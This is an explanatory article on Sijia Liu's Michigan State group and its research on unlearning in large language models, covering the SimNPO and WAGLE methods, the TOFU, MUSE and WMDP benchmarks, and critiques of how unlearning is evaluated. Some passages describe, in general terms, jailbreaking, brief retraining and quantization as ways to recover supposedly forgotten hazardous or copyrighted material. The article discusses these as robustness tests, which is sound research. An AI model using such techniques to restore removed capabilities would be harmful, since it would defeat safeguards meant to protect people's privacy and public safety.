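# Sijia Liu's OPTML group and its research on unlearning in large language models

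## The group and its account of what unlearning should achieve

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data, or an ability the model learned from that data, no longer affects its output, while the rest of its performance stays intact. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and many computer scientists read that right as also covering models trained on the data. Developers have more reasons to want unlearning for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because their training text comes from across the web and includes private details, copyrighted books and material that could help someone build a weapon.

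The OPTML (Optimization and Trustworthy Machine Learning) group studies unlearning at Michigan State University under Sijia Liu. Liu's background is in optimization, the mathematics of tuning a model's weights, and adversarial robustness, the study of how models hold up when someone tries to break them. He earned his doctorate at Syracuse University and was on the research staff of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab from 2018 to 2020, according to the lab's profile *Sijia Liu*. He is still an affiliated professor there, according to the profile *Sijia Liu* from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that lists him in its program on trustworthy AI. The group started with image models. Its code page includes a 2023 paper arguing that unlearning is simpler in a sparse network, one with many weights set to zero, and SalUn (2024), which uses gradients to pick which weights to change in image classifiers and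 image generators. In his undated talk slides *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Liu calls unlearning "surgery" and sorts the group's work by how to unlearn, where in the model to do it, and which data to use.

### Retraining and its substitutes

What a trained network learns from a document is spread over billions of numerical weights and mixed with what it learned from everything else, so an engineer can't look it up and delete it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a large team of computer scientists and legal scholars, points out that a developer can remove information from the training data but not from the weights. The sure method is therefore to take the document out of the data and train a new model from scratch, because text left out of training cannot shape the result. Researchers call this exact unlearning, or the gold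 standard, and judge methods that need less computation by how close they come to it. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey led from Michigan State but without Liu, defines the goal as finding, among all the output distributions p that a method can reach, the one with the smallest distance D(p, p*) from the retrained model's output distribution p*.

Retraining without the unwanted data is a mostly theoretical standard for language models. A single training run is very expensive, each new deletion request would require another, and the developer would first have to find every passage that contains the unwanted information. Approximate methods instead adjust the model that has already been trained.

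They usually need two sets of examples. The forget set stands for what has to go. It need not come from the original training data; a developer can synthesize examples about a dangerous topic. The retain set stands for what the model should keep. The group's position paper, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, gives the usual objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

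Here θ is the model's weights, x is a prompt, and ℓ is the prediction loss, which is low when the model gives the target answer a high probability. The forget term trains the model to give a new answer, y_f, to prompts from the forget set D_f. The retain term trains it to keep giving the right answer, y, to prompts from the retain set D_r. λ sets the weight of the retain term relative to the forget term.

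The choice of y_f matters a good deal. If a developer trains the model to reply "I don't know", it may also start refusing questions it ought to answer. In a 2023 experiment, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned a model on Harry Potter text in which they had replaced the books' own terms with generic ones, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". Liu and colleagues worry that such substitutions blur the line between a legitimate answer and a hallucination, a fluent but false statement.

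Gradient ascent does not use y_f. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, whereas gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, so the true answer becomes less and less probable. It minimizes E[log π(y | x)], where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the true answer y. This objective has no lower bound, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so the optimizer keeps changing the weights long after the answer has gone. The method also treats every word alike. Ren and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the author of an invented book, *Watermelon on the Moon*. Lowering the probability of "was born in" along with that of the birth year damages the model's ordinary English without protecting anyone's privacy. At worst, the model collapses and produces gibberish.

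GradDiff (gradient difference) restores the retain term by combining gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. This limits the damage, but the ascent term is still unbounded below, and the two terms can push the same weights in opposite directions. That is part of why NPO and the group's SimNPO replace the forget loss.

Four test sets recur in this research. TOFU has 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors; researchers first fine-tune a model on them, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent. MUSE uses real news and book text in a similar way, and also tests for privacy leaks and for damage from repeated unlearning requests. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which the model learned about in its original training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and a drop in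 its score after unlearning shows that the model's general knowledge was damaged.

### What the position paper asks for

The position paper went online in February 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it a year later. Three of its fourteen authors were at Michigan State. The rest came from IBM Research, ByteDance, MIT, Stanford, the University of North Carolina and the University of California, Santa Cruz, so it represents the views of more than one laboratory.

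Liu and colleagues define LLM unlearning as efficiently eliminating the influence of specific "unlearning targets", and the associated capabilities, while preserving performance on everything else. The definition has four parts. The target may be a set of data points or a whole concept. Erasing its influence involves asking which data and which parts of the model produced an unwanted output. Effectiveness depends on a scope, the boundary between questions the model should now fail and questions it should still answer. Efficiency covers how much computation unlearning takes, as well as cases where the developer cannot trace the relevant data or has no access to the model's weights. They tabulated earlier studies on these points and found one that did not measure forgetting and another that did not measure damage to the rest of the model.

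Their Harry Potter example shows why an unlearning target is harder to define than it sounds. A model that recites details from the series may have trained on the novels or on fan discussions of them, or it may be retrieving text from a search engine as it answers. Removing the novels addresses only one of these sources. Eldan and Russinovich therefore set out to stop the output of Harry Potter content regardless of where the model had learned it, which means the target is no longer a list of documents.

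The paper describes two uses for unlearning. The first is removing the influence of particular data, to protect copyright and privacy. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, demanded that WW International destroy a model built on health data that its weight-loss app had illegally collected from children. The paper suggests that unlearning could remove the influence of such data while keeping the model. The second use is removing harmful capabilities, such as producing toxic text or giving instructions for weapons. Here the paper presents unlearning as a cheaper alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model to behave well, because bad examples, which users report for free, are easier to collect than good ones.

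Most of the paper's recommendations concern testing. A model's failure to answer the exact questions in the forget set is weak evidence that it has unlearned the material. Testers should also paraphrase the questions, combine several facts into one question, or switch languages, since forgetting trained on English examples may not carry over to others. They should check that the model can still answer harmless questions close to the target; the paper's example is unlearning economics while retaining econometrics. They should also try to recover the material by jailbreaking the model (writing prompts designed to get around its restrictions) or briefly training it further. Even quantization, a routine rounding of the weights to save memory, has brought copyrighted text back. The paper proposes building such attacks into the training itself, as a game between a defender who unlearns and an attacker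 who tries to recover the material. This takes a lot of computation, which is one reason the paper favors localized updates, which change only the layers, neurons or weights that matter for the target. WAGLE is the group's own attempt at such updates.

The paper closes with three standards for unlearning: generality, authenticity and precision. Generality means that a method works across kinds of target, data and model access, including models whose weights are unavailable to the developer. Authenticity means that the removal holds up under many forms of evaluation, especially adversarial ones. Precision means that the scope of unlearning is clearly defined and the model performs normally outside it. The paper concedes that measurement lags behind these standards, as existing tests do a poor job of determining whether a given text was in a language model's training data.

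### Can a filter count as unlearning?

In one of the paper's firmer judgments, Liu and colleagues argue that methods that change the prompt but not the model's weights "may not yield genuinely unlearned models" and could give weaker results. They compare these methods to a class of image-recognition defenses that looked secure only because they hid the gradients attackers relied on.

Yet according to the same passage, prompting and filtering can match fine-tuning. It cites *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Chris Yuhao Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) for this finding, but the passage's wording closely follows the abstract of *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that did something rather different.

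Thaker and colleagues tested very simple guardrails. For Harry Potter, they told the model to answer as if it had never heard of the books. This halved a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score for familiarity with the series, a smaller drop than fine-tuning achieved, but it also cut accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 58 to 19 percent. On TOFU the instruction had no effect. Filtering the output worked much better. When GPT-4 checked each answer for the forgotten authors' names, the system refused 92 to 98 percent of the questions it should refuse and got more than 99 percent of the others right. Plain keyword matching did about as well because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author, so its success reflects the design of TOFU more than the strength of the method.

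WMDP was a harder case. The comparison there was with RMU, a fine-tuning method that steers the model's internal activations on hazardous text toward a random vector. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would give 25%.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU virology | MMLU overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
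| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 25.9 | 57.1 |
| Prompt only | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 46.1 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 48.2 | 56.6 |

RMU removes more biology knowledge than the filter does. It also reduces the model's accuracy to chance on MMLU's virology questions, which the model was supposed to remain able to answer. As in the econometrics problem, averaging across subjects hides this loss, so the overall MMLU score barely changes.

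Chris Yuhao Liu and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the position paper, built a more elaborate system. A classifier flags prompts that fall within the forget scope, and the system corrupts the numerical representation of those prompts before the model processes them. They chose not to use a stock refusal because a model retrained without the data would be unlikely to give one. Since the method leaves the model's weights unchanged, they could apply it to 100 models of up to 236 billion parameters. They call the result "weak unlearning", meaning that only the outputs should resemble those of a retrained model.

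So the position paper is right that such a model has unlearned nothing, if unlearning means changing the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. Whether a filter protects the data less well than fine-tuning depends on who is querying the model. Thaker and colleagues assumed users who reach the model only through a company's interface and don't try to trick it, which leaves out the attacks that most worry Liu's group. But they also noted that fine-tuning had proved brittle, and that nobody had conclusively shown it to protect the data better. Benchmarks at the time measured only outputs, so they could not settle the question. Filters are still used as a baseline. *ICCU* (2026) tests them on TOFU and WMDP in a setting where one filter must cover every removal request made so far.

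### One name for two jobs

The position paper defines unlearning as removing both the influence of data and the associated capabilities. It describes the first as more important for intellectual property and the second as more important for safety, but gives both the same objective and standards. Several researchers have since argued that this is a mistake.

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression in a paper that shares an author, Sanmi Koyejo, with the position paper and cites it among works proposing unlearning for safety. Removal takes the effect of data out of the weights, while suppression keeps content out of the output. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A model retrained without any record of a phone number may still produce that number, because it has learned from other records what phone numbers look like. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on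 pictures under Creative Commons licenses, will draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's snapshots from Disney World.

The problem is worse for dangerous knowledge. High school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, so no list of documents can define what to delete, and a user can supply missing facts in the prompt. The gold standard, a model retrained without the deleted data, is the right comparison when someone asks a company to delete her records, but even a perfectly retrained model might still be able to help with a weapon.

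Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from within safety research in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Stephen Casper is an author of both their paper and the position paper. They rate privacy as the most viable use of unlearning, since a privacy request names particular data points. Unlearning is less viable for capabilities, because a model may rebuild them from harmless knowledge that it kept. Removal can also do harm, since a model that has lost detailed knowledge about security flaws may no longer spot them. Bogen and colleagues are less hopeful even about privacy, because it is unclear whether a request to delete someone's photographs covers a family portrait, or a street scene with that person in the background.

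They also say that methods which only suppress output look more like alignment (training a model to behave as its developers want) than like unlearning. Liu insists on the opposite in his slides, where he says that alignment shapes responses, whereas unlearning erases what lies behind them and must be "deep" enough that nobody can easily reverse it. The disagreement is partly about words, but it is also a factual one about what existing methods do.

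Ren and colleagues tried to answer that. They first sorted methods by intention. Gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO aim at removal, while refusal training, RMU and corrupted prompts aim at suppression. After reviewing the evidence on gradient ascent, they concluded that it too suppresses knowledge. In one experiment on TOFU, the model started with similar internal representations of the authors it was meant to forget, those it was meant to keep, and others it had never seen. A model that had truly forgotten the first group should treat them like the unseen authors. After unlearning, the kept and unseen authors were still close together, but the "forgotten" ones had moved far from both, so the model was distinguishing them better than before. When researchers put a forget question next to an ordinary one, the model failed the ordinary one too. On this reading, gradient ascent trains something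 like a filter into the weights, which blurs the position paper's distinction between changing the model and guarding the prompt.

Ren and colleagues found no theory that guarantees removal from a language model and no conclusive way to verify it. They think suppression is enough for many commercial products. That view is reasonable when users can only type prompts into a company's website, but much less so when they have the model's weights and can train it further.

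## SimNPO: a forgetting objective without a reference model

Gradient ascent keeps pushing down the probability of an unwanted answer, however low it already is. In 2024 Ruiqi Zhang, Licong Lin, Yu Bai and Song Mei proposed negative preference optimization (NPO), which pushes less as the answer becomes less probable. Three of the four then worked with Liu's group on NPO's weaknesses. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced these to the way NPO measures progress against the original model, and proposed SimNPO, which removes that comparison.

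### How NPO slows down

NPO adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training on pairs of answers in which people preferred one and rejected the other. A forget set contains only answers to reject, so NPO keeps only that half of the loss:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

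Here π_θ(y | x) is the answer's probability under the model in training, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before unlearning. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. As π_θ falls far below π_ref, the sigmoid approaches 1 and the loss approaches its lower bound of 0, whereas the gradient ascent loss has no lower bound.

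The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient ascent step, ∇log π_θ(y | x), multiplied by a weight:

$$w_\theta(x,y)=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

This weight is always 1 in gradient ascent, but in NPO it starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the answer becomes less probable than it originally was, so the model drifts from its starting point much more slowly. If β is very close to 0, the weight stays near 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent. In practice, developers add the usual retain term, as in GradDiff.

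### Two faults in NPO

NPO slows its updates on an answer based on how far the answer's probability has fallen from its original value, not on how low it is now. An answer that the original model barely knew must therefore fall as far as one it had memorized before the updates slow. Fan and colleagues call this reference model bias, and they found two problems that they attribute to it.

One problem with NPO is that it distributes unlearning poorly across the forget set. The researchers tested this on TOFU, with 5 percent of the questions to forget, and measured forget quality, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the model resembles a retrained one. NPO scored 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. In a second test, they split the forget set in two, trained the original model on only one half, and then applied each method to both halves. NPO scored 0.47 on the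 half the model had never trained on and 0.00 on the half it had memorized, which was the half that needed unlearning. SimNPO scored 0.70 on both and also kept more utility, 0.57 against 0.49. Before any unlearning, the model scored only 0.01 on the half it had never seen, which is odd because one would expect it to resemble a retrained model there. The two halves may overlap in content.

NPO's other problem occurs at the start of training, when the model is identical to its reference. Every answer has a weight of 1, regardless of how hard it is to forget, so NPO begins as gradient ascent. On TOFU, the model's utility dropped more under NPO than under SimNPO in the first few passes through the data, before NPO's weights shrank enough to slow the updates.

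### The SimNPO loss

Simply deleting π_ref from NPO's weight does not work, because the weight becomes a constant and the method is gradient ascent again. Fan and colleagues instead borrowed from SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one). With |y| for the number of tokens in the answer, the loss becomes:

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

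The margin γ can demand stricter forgetting, but the best balance in their tests came from setting it to 0. The gradient is then again a gradient ascent step times a weight:

$$w'_\theta(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}$$

The quantity π_θ(y | x)^{1/|y|} is the geometric mean of the probabilities the current model assigns to the tokens in y. Apart from the division by length, SimNPO's weight therefore depends only on this mean.

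In a hypothetical example, one answer has 10 tokens and another has 50. β is 0.1 for NPO and 2.5 for SimNPO, both within the ranges the paper searched. The original model gives the tokens in each answer an average probability of 0.9, and unlearning lowers this to 0.3.

| Average token probability | Answer length | NPO weight | SimNPO weight | SimNPO weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (original model) | 10 | 1 | 0.087 | 0.87 |
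| 0.9 (original model) | 50 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.0094 | 0.094 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 0.008 | 0.0019 | 0.094 |

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient for the 50-token answer has five times as many terms. NPO starts by giving both answers full weight, so the long one can dominate the update. Once the average token probability in both answers has fallen to 0.3, NPO's weight is almost zero for the long answer but still half its starting value for the short one, because the long answer's total probability has fallen by a factor of 3⁵⁰ and the short one's by only 3¹⁰. With SimNPO, weight times length is the same for both answers at each stage, so how much an answer is forgotten no longer depends on its length.

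The same formulas help explain the split test. Suppose two 10-token answers start with average token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. NPO gives both a weight of 1, while SimNPO gives the better-memorized answer nearly three times the weight of the other (0.087 against 0.030). Once both probabilities have fallen to 0.3, NPO gives more weight to the answer that was less memorized at the start (0.75 against 0.50), while SimNPO weights the two equally.

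How much of the gain comes from dropping the reference model is less clear than the paper's framing suggests. For well-memorized answers, SimNPO's weight multiplied by answer length starts at 0.87, close to gradient ascent's 1, so its early steps differ from gradient ascent mainly in the division by length. Setting β to 0 removes the brake and leaves only that division, yet the method still had much better forget quality than GradDiff. Fan and colleagues also estimated that the number of steps needed to forget an answer falls in proportion to its length under NPO but doesn't depend on length under SimNPO. But their estimate for NPO leaves out the reference model, so the bias toward long answers must come at least partly from adding up tokens.

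They also tested both methods on artificial data, where they could control length and memorization. They trained a small GPT-2 model on random sequences drawn from ten symbols, with one group of symbols to keep and two to forget. In one test, the sequences were 5 symbols long in one forget group and 20 in the other. By the time NPO matched a retrained model on the short sequences, it had damaged the retained group more than SimNPO had. When the model had trained on only one of the forget groups, NPO again unlearned the two less evenly than SimNPO did.

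### Results on the benchmarks

Forget quality, TOFU's main measure of forgetting, is the p-value of a statistical test. The test uses a truth ratio for each question in the forget set, which compares the probability of wrong answers with that of a paraphrased right answer. It checks whether the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models could have come from the same distribution. A low p-value is evidence that the two models differ, but a high one means only that the test found no difference in this statistic. The answers may still be recoverable from the unlearned model's weights.

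A p-value also doesn't measure how far a model is from the retrained one. If two models behaved identically and the test's assumptions held, repeated p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The difference between NPO's 0.79 and SimNPO's 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that SimNPO is closer to retraining, even though the paper averages over five runs. The difference between either of them and GradDiff, whose p-value is below one in a hundred million, is much stronger evidence that GradDiff is further from retraining.

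The table gives the main results, from models of about seven billion parameters. Effectiveness on WMDP is one minus accuracy on the hazardous biology questions, so random guessing scores 0.75.

| Method | TOFU 5%: forget quality | TOFU 5%: utility | TOFU 10%: forget quality | TOFU 10%: utility | WMDP: effectiveness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
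| GradDiff | below 0.01 | 0.56 | below 0.01 | 0.54 | – | – |
| RMU | – | – | – | – | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

TOFU's utility score does not reflect a large loss on data the model should retain. The score combines results on the invented authors the model should remember, on real authors and on facts about the world. After SimNPO unlearned 10 percent of the data, utility was 0.62, the same as the original model's, but the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones for those invented authors fell from 0.98 to 0.54. NPO did worse, at 0.44.

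The sample answers show a clearer difference between the methods. When asked for the name of an author born in Beijing, the retrained model generated the invented name "Zhen Xu" and the SimNPO model generated another, "Jordan Riley Stone". The NPO model answered that the name was not disclosed, but its answer also included the German word "Hinweis" and repeated itself. On another question, both unlearned models just repeated the word "running".

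The detailed forget-set columns of the TOFU tables seem inconsistent, so they need careful reading. They are labeled as one minus the overlap with the correct answer and one minus the correct answer's probability, so higher values should mean more forgetting. The rows for the original and retrained models fit these labels, but the rows for the unlearning methods seem to give the raw overlap and probability instead. For example, gradient ascent destroys the model but has 0.00 in both columns. The inconsistency doesn't affect forget quality or utility.

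On MUSE's news articles, SimNPO beat NPO but was still far from matching retraining. The privacy leakage score measures how easily someone could detect that the model trained on the forgotten text. Retraining scores 0, the original model −98.71, NPO 108.91 and SimNPO 72.93. Both methods overshoot, so the forgotten articles look less familiar than text the model never saw. SimNPO also reproduces less of the articles' wording than the retrained model does (2.34 against 20.75) but answers more questions about their content correctly (44.84 against 33.32). On MUSE's Harry Potter books, SimNPO kept about twice as much of the knowledge it was meant to retain as NPO did (48.27 against 23.71). The paper gives two figures for SimNPO's privacy leakage on the books, −31.17 in the text and −19.82 in the table.

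SimNPO's weakest result is on WMDP. SimNPO and NPO both reduce the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions nearly to chance, but SimNPO lowers MMLU accuracy by 11 points, whereas RMU lowers it by 2 and forgets slightly less. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to RMU changing only three layers while the other two methods change the whole model. They concede that any method that pushes a model away from its original state will lose some utility, especially when the target is a capability. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* proposes a fairer way to compare methods that differ in both forgetting and utility, which is to restore each model's performance on data not targeted for forgetting and then compare only the forgetting. In a small relearning test on TOFU, SimNPO's forget quality declined more slowly than NPO's.

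### Independent rankings

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code library for unlearning that covered 13 methods by the time they presented it at NeurIPS. They compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning attempts for each. SimNPO came first with 0.53, just ahead of RMU at 0.52. NPO scored 0.15, and a retrained model scored 0.58.

These totals are harmonic means of three scores, for memorization, privacy and utility, so one very low score pulls the total down sharply. NPO did well on memorization and utility but got 0.06 on privacy. SimNPO's memorization score was lower than NPO's, 0.32 against 0.52, but almost identical to the 0.31 of the retrained model, which unlearning aims to match. With an ordinary average of the three scores, SimNPO would still win, but GradDiff would rise from last place to second. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking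 schemes give very different orders, and that the results also depend on which tuned version is entered.

They also tested the metrics. They trained 30 models with the target knowledge and 30 without it, and checked how well each metric distinguished the two groups. The truth ratio, which is the basis for forget quality, scored highest, at 0.95 out of 1. But it scored only 0.43 for robustness to relearning, because after brief further training on the forget set, it often showed knowledge returning much faster than in a model that had never had it. Extraction strength, a measure of memorized text, was the best metric overall.

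### Do the benchmarks measure forgetting?

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that such benchmarks are weak measures of progress and sometimes "actively misleading". Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 they surveyed, 82 percent used separate forget and retain questions, which lets a method succeed by recognizing which kind it has received. Real questions may mix the two. On TOFU, a model trained by preference optimization refused to answer either half of a mixed question. On WMDP, they replaced one wrong answer choice in each harmless question with "SARS-CoV-2". This should make no difference, and the original model's accuracy generally rose, but RMU's fell by about 28 percent across MMLU.

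Thaker and colleagues also found that the classifier in the first version of the embedding-corrupted prompts method had learned a shortcut. The test software put the subject in front of each question, and harmless subjects often included the word "college". Without the subject, the classifier was right only 37 percent of the time. They did not test SimNPO, so their results cast doubt on the benchmarks on which it did well, but not directly on the method.

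*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that a model can score near zero on TOFU's measures while giving the sensitive information in other words. It attributes this to NPO-type methods shifting probability from the original answer to phrases with a similar meaning. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2025) proposed extra measures for such cases, covering word variety, sentence meaning and factual correctness.

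A year after SimNPO, Liu's own group compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and concluded that multiple-choice tests often overstate success. A model's choice among four options is weak evidence of what it writes when it answers freely. Models trained with NPO, SimNPO and related methods often forget too much and produce broken text when asked about the forgotten topic. MMLU can't fully capture this failure because it is also multiple-choice. RMU and related methods better preserve a model's ability to write.

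Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for this kind of damage inside the model by measuring how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of its predictions to each weight. They did this on hazardous text, on harmless text from the same fields and on general text. For SimNPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the change was 6.56 percent on the hazardous text and 11.62 percent on the harmless text from the same fields. For RMU, it was 7.05 and 6.04 percent. The uncertainty ranges for SimNPO overlap, and across twelve methods this measure did not track the loss of accuracy, so these figures don't prove that SimNPO damages neighboring knowledge more than its target. The damage is clearer in perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less probable under the model. SimNPO multiplied perplexity by about 10³⁰ on the hazardous text and 10²⁹ on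 the harmless text from the same fields, but by only 1.1 on general text. The pattern depends on the task, since on the MUSE books the change was concentrated on the target.

A model can forget too much around a topic and still forget too little of a particular fact. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of differently worded questions about the same scientific claims, unlearned one set and tested the model on both. With SimNPO and a retain set, the 7B OLMo 3 model's exact-match accuracy on the unlearned computer science questions fell from 94 to 65 percent, but it stayed at 89 percent on the reworded questions. When the second set was unlearned instead, accuracy on that set fell from 89 to 46 percent, while accuracy on the first was still 92 percent. GradDiff and NPO mostly failed in the same way on this model.

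## WAGLE: choosing which weights to change and which data to forget

RMU preserves general knowledge better than NPO and SimNPO, which suggests that it matters which weights a method updates. In *WAGLE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed a way to choose individual weights to update.

The group had already found that pruning, which removes the weights that contribute least, makes unlearning easier in image classifiers. Jia and colleagues tested whether this was also true of language models, using Wanda, a pruning method that ranks weights by their size and the strength of their inputs. They ran NPO on TOFU and updated only the weights that Wanda would keep. Forgetting dropped sharply as Wanda excluded more weights. A pruning score measures how much a weight matters to the model's general performance and is computed without the forget set, so it can exclude weights that need to change.

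### From two losses to one score

WAGLE estimates how much the forget loss would change if a weight were slightly larger or smaller, given that the model must still minimize the retain loss. Jia and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels:

$$\text{find}\;\; \ell_f\big(\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon)\big)-\ell_f\big(\theta^*(\mathbf{1})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\ell_r(\epsilon\odot\theta)$$

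Here ε is a list of multipliers, one for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its multiplier. Multipliers of 1 leave the model unchanged. WAGLE tests one weight by setting its multiplier to 1 + μ, where μ is small. The lower level then readjusts the model to minimize the retain loss ℓ_r, and the upper level measures the resulting change in the forget loss ℓ_f.

Nobody can retrain a seven-billion-parameter model once for each weight, so Jia and colleagues approximate the answer. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the change in forget loss with its slope times μ. That slope depends on how the readjusted model θ* moves as ε changes. At a minimum the gradient of the retain loss is zero, and differentiating that condition gives the movement, called the implicit gradient, without any retraining. But the calculation involves inverting the Hessian, the matrix of the retain loss's second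 derivatives, which is far too large to compute. They therefore assume that the Hessian is γ times the identity matrix. In other words, the loss curves equally in every direction and the weights don't interact, so the inversion becomes division by γ. After dropping a term in μ² and the common factor μ, they get a score for weight i:

$$S_i=\theta_i\,g_{f,i}-\frac{1}{\gamma}\,g_{r,i}\,g_{f,i}$$

where g_f and g_r are the gradients of the forget and retain losses at the original model. The first term is an existing pruning score, SNIP, applied to the forget loss. The second accounts for the retain loss.

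For a weight θ = 0.5 with g_f = 0.2 and γ = 1, the score is 0.10 if the retain loss doesn't depend on the weight, so that g_r = 0. If g_r = 0.3, lowering the weight reduces both losses, and the score falls to 0.04. If g_r = −0.3, lowering the weight helps forgetting but hurts retention, and the score rises to 0.16.

WAGLE ranks the weights by the magnitude of their scores and builds a mask m, with a 1 for each weight near the top and a 0 for the rest. Unlearning then proceeds as usual, with GradDiff, NPO or another loss, on the model m ⊙ θ + (1 − m) ⊙ θ₀, so the weights with a 0 keep their original values θ₀. Computing the mask for TOFU took about four minutes, compared with 30 for the unlearning itself.

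The derivation is less rigorous than it looks. Taken literally, the two-level problem gives every weight a score of zero, because the lower level can undo the change. If ε multiplies a weight by 1.01, dividing that weight by 1.01 restores the original model. The score is nonzero only because the approximation leaves out the curvature term that represents this readjustment. The retain gradient g_r would also be zero if the original model minimized the retain loss, as the derivation assumes. The score is better treated as a rule of thumb and judged by its results.

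### What the ranking selects

For TOFU and WMDP, Jia and colleagues set γ to 10⁻⁶, which multiplies the second term by a million. In the toy case, the score is then about −60,000 for g_r = 0.3 and +60,000 for g_r = −0.3, and stays at 0.10 for g_r = 0. The first term matters only when a weight's retain gradient is less than about a millionth of the weight's own size.

Ranking by magnitude discards the sign, so the first two weights score almost the same, even though the two goals agree on one and conflict on the other. The third weight, which affects only forgetting, ranks far below them. That is odd for a method meant to find weights that matter for unlearning but have little effect on utility. The appendix doesn't discuss the sign.

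They set γ to 10⁴ for unlearning Harry Potter and 10⁶ for reducing toxic output. The second term then almost vanishes, so the score is close to the pruning score. In all four tasks, then, one of the two terms determines nearly all of the score. They vary γ because a retain set that resembles the training data gives small gradients and needs a small γ, while an unrepresentative one needs a large γ.

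WAGLE's mask worked best when it let 80 to 95 percent of the weights change and froze the rest, which is much less selective than the word "localized" suggests. On TOFU, the mask selected more weights to update from the MLP layers and from the value and output parts of the attention layers than from the query and key parts. It also selected more from early and middle layers than from late ones.

### Results

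The table compares ways of choosing which weights NPO updates. WMDP effectiveness is the average over biology and cybersecurity. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

| Weights updated | WMDP: effectiveness | MMLU | TOFU: effectiveness | TOFU: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.461 | 0.582 | 0.245 | 0.904 |
| All | 0.687 | 0.375 | 0.958 | 0.562 |
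| Random choice | – | – | 0.955 | 0.423 |
| Largest weights | 0.602 | 0.495 | 0.267 | 0.896 |
| Wanda | 0.512 | 0.552 | 0.329 | 0.863 |
| LoRA | 0.536 | 0.525 | 0.940 | 0.680 |
| WAGLE | 0.703 | 0.503 | 0.960 | 0.619 |

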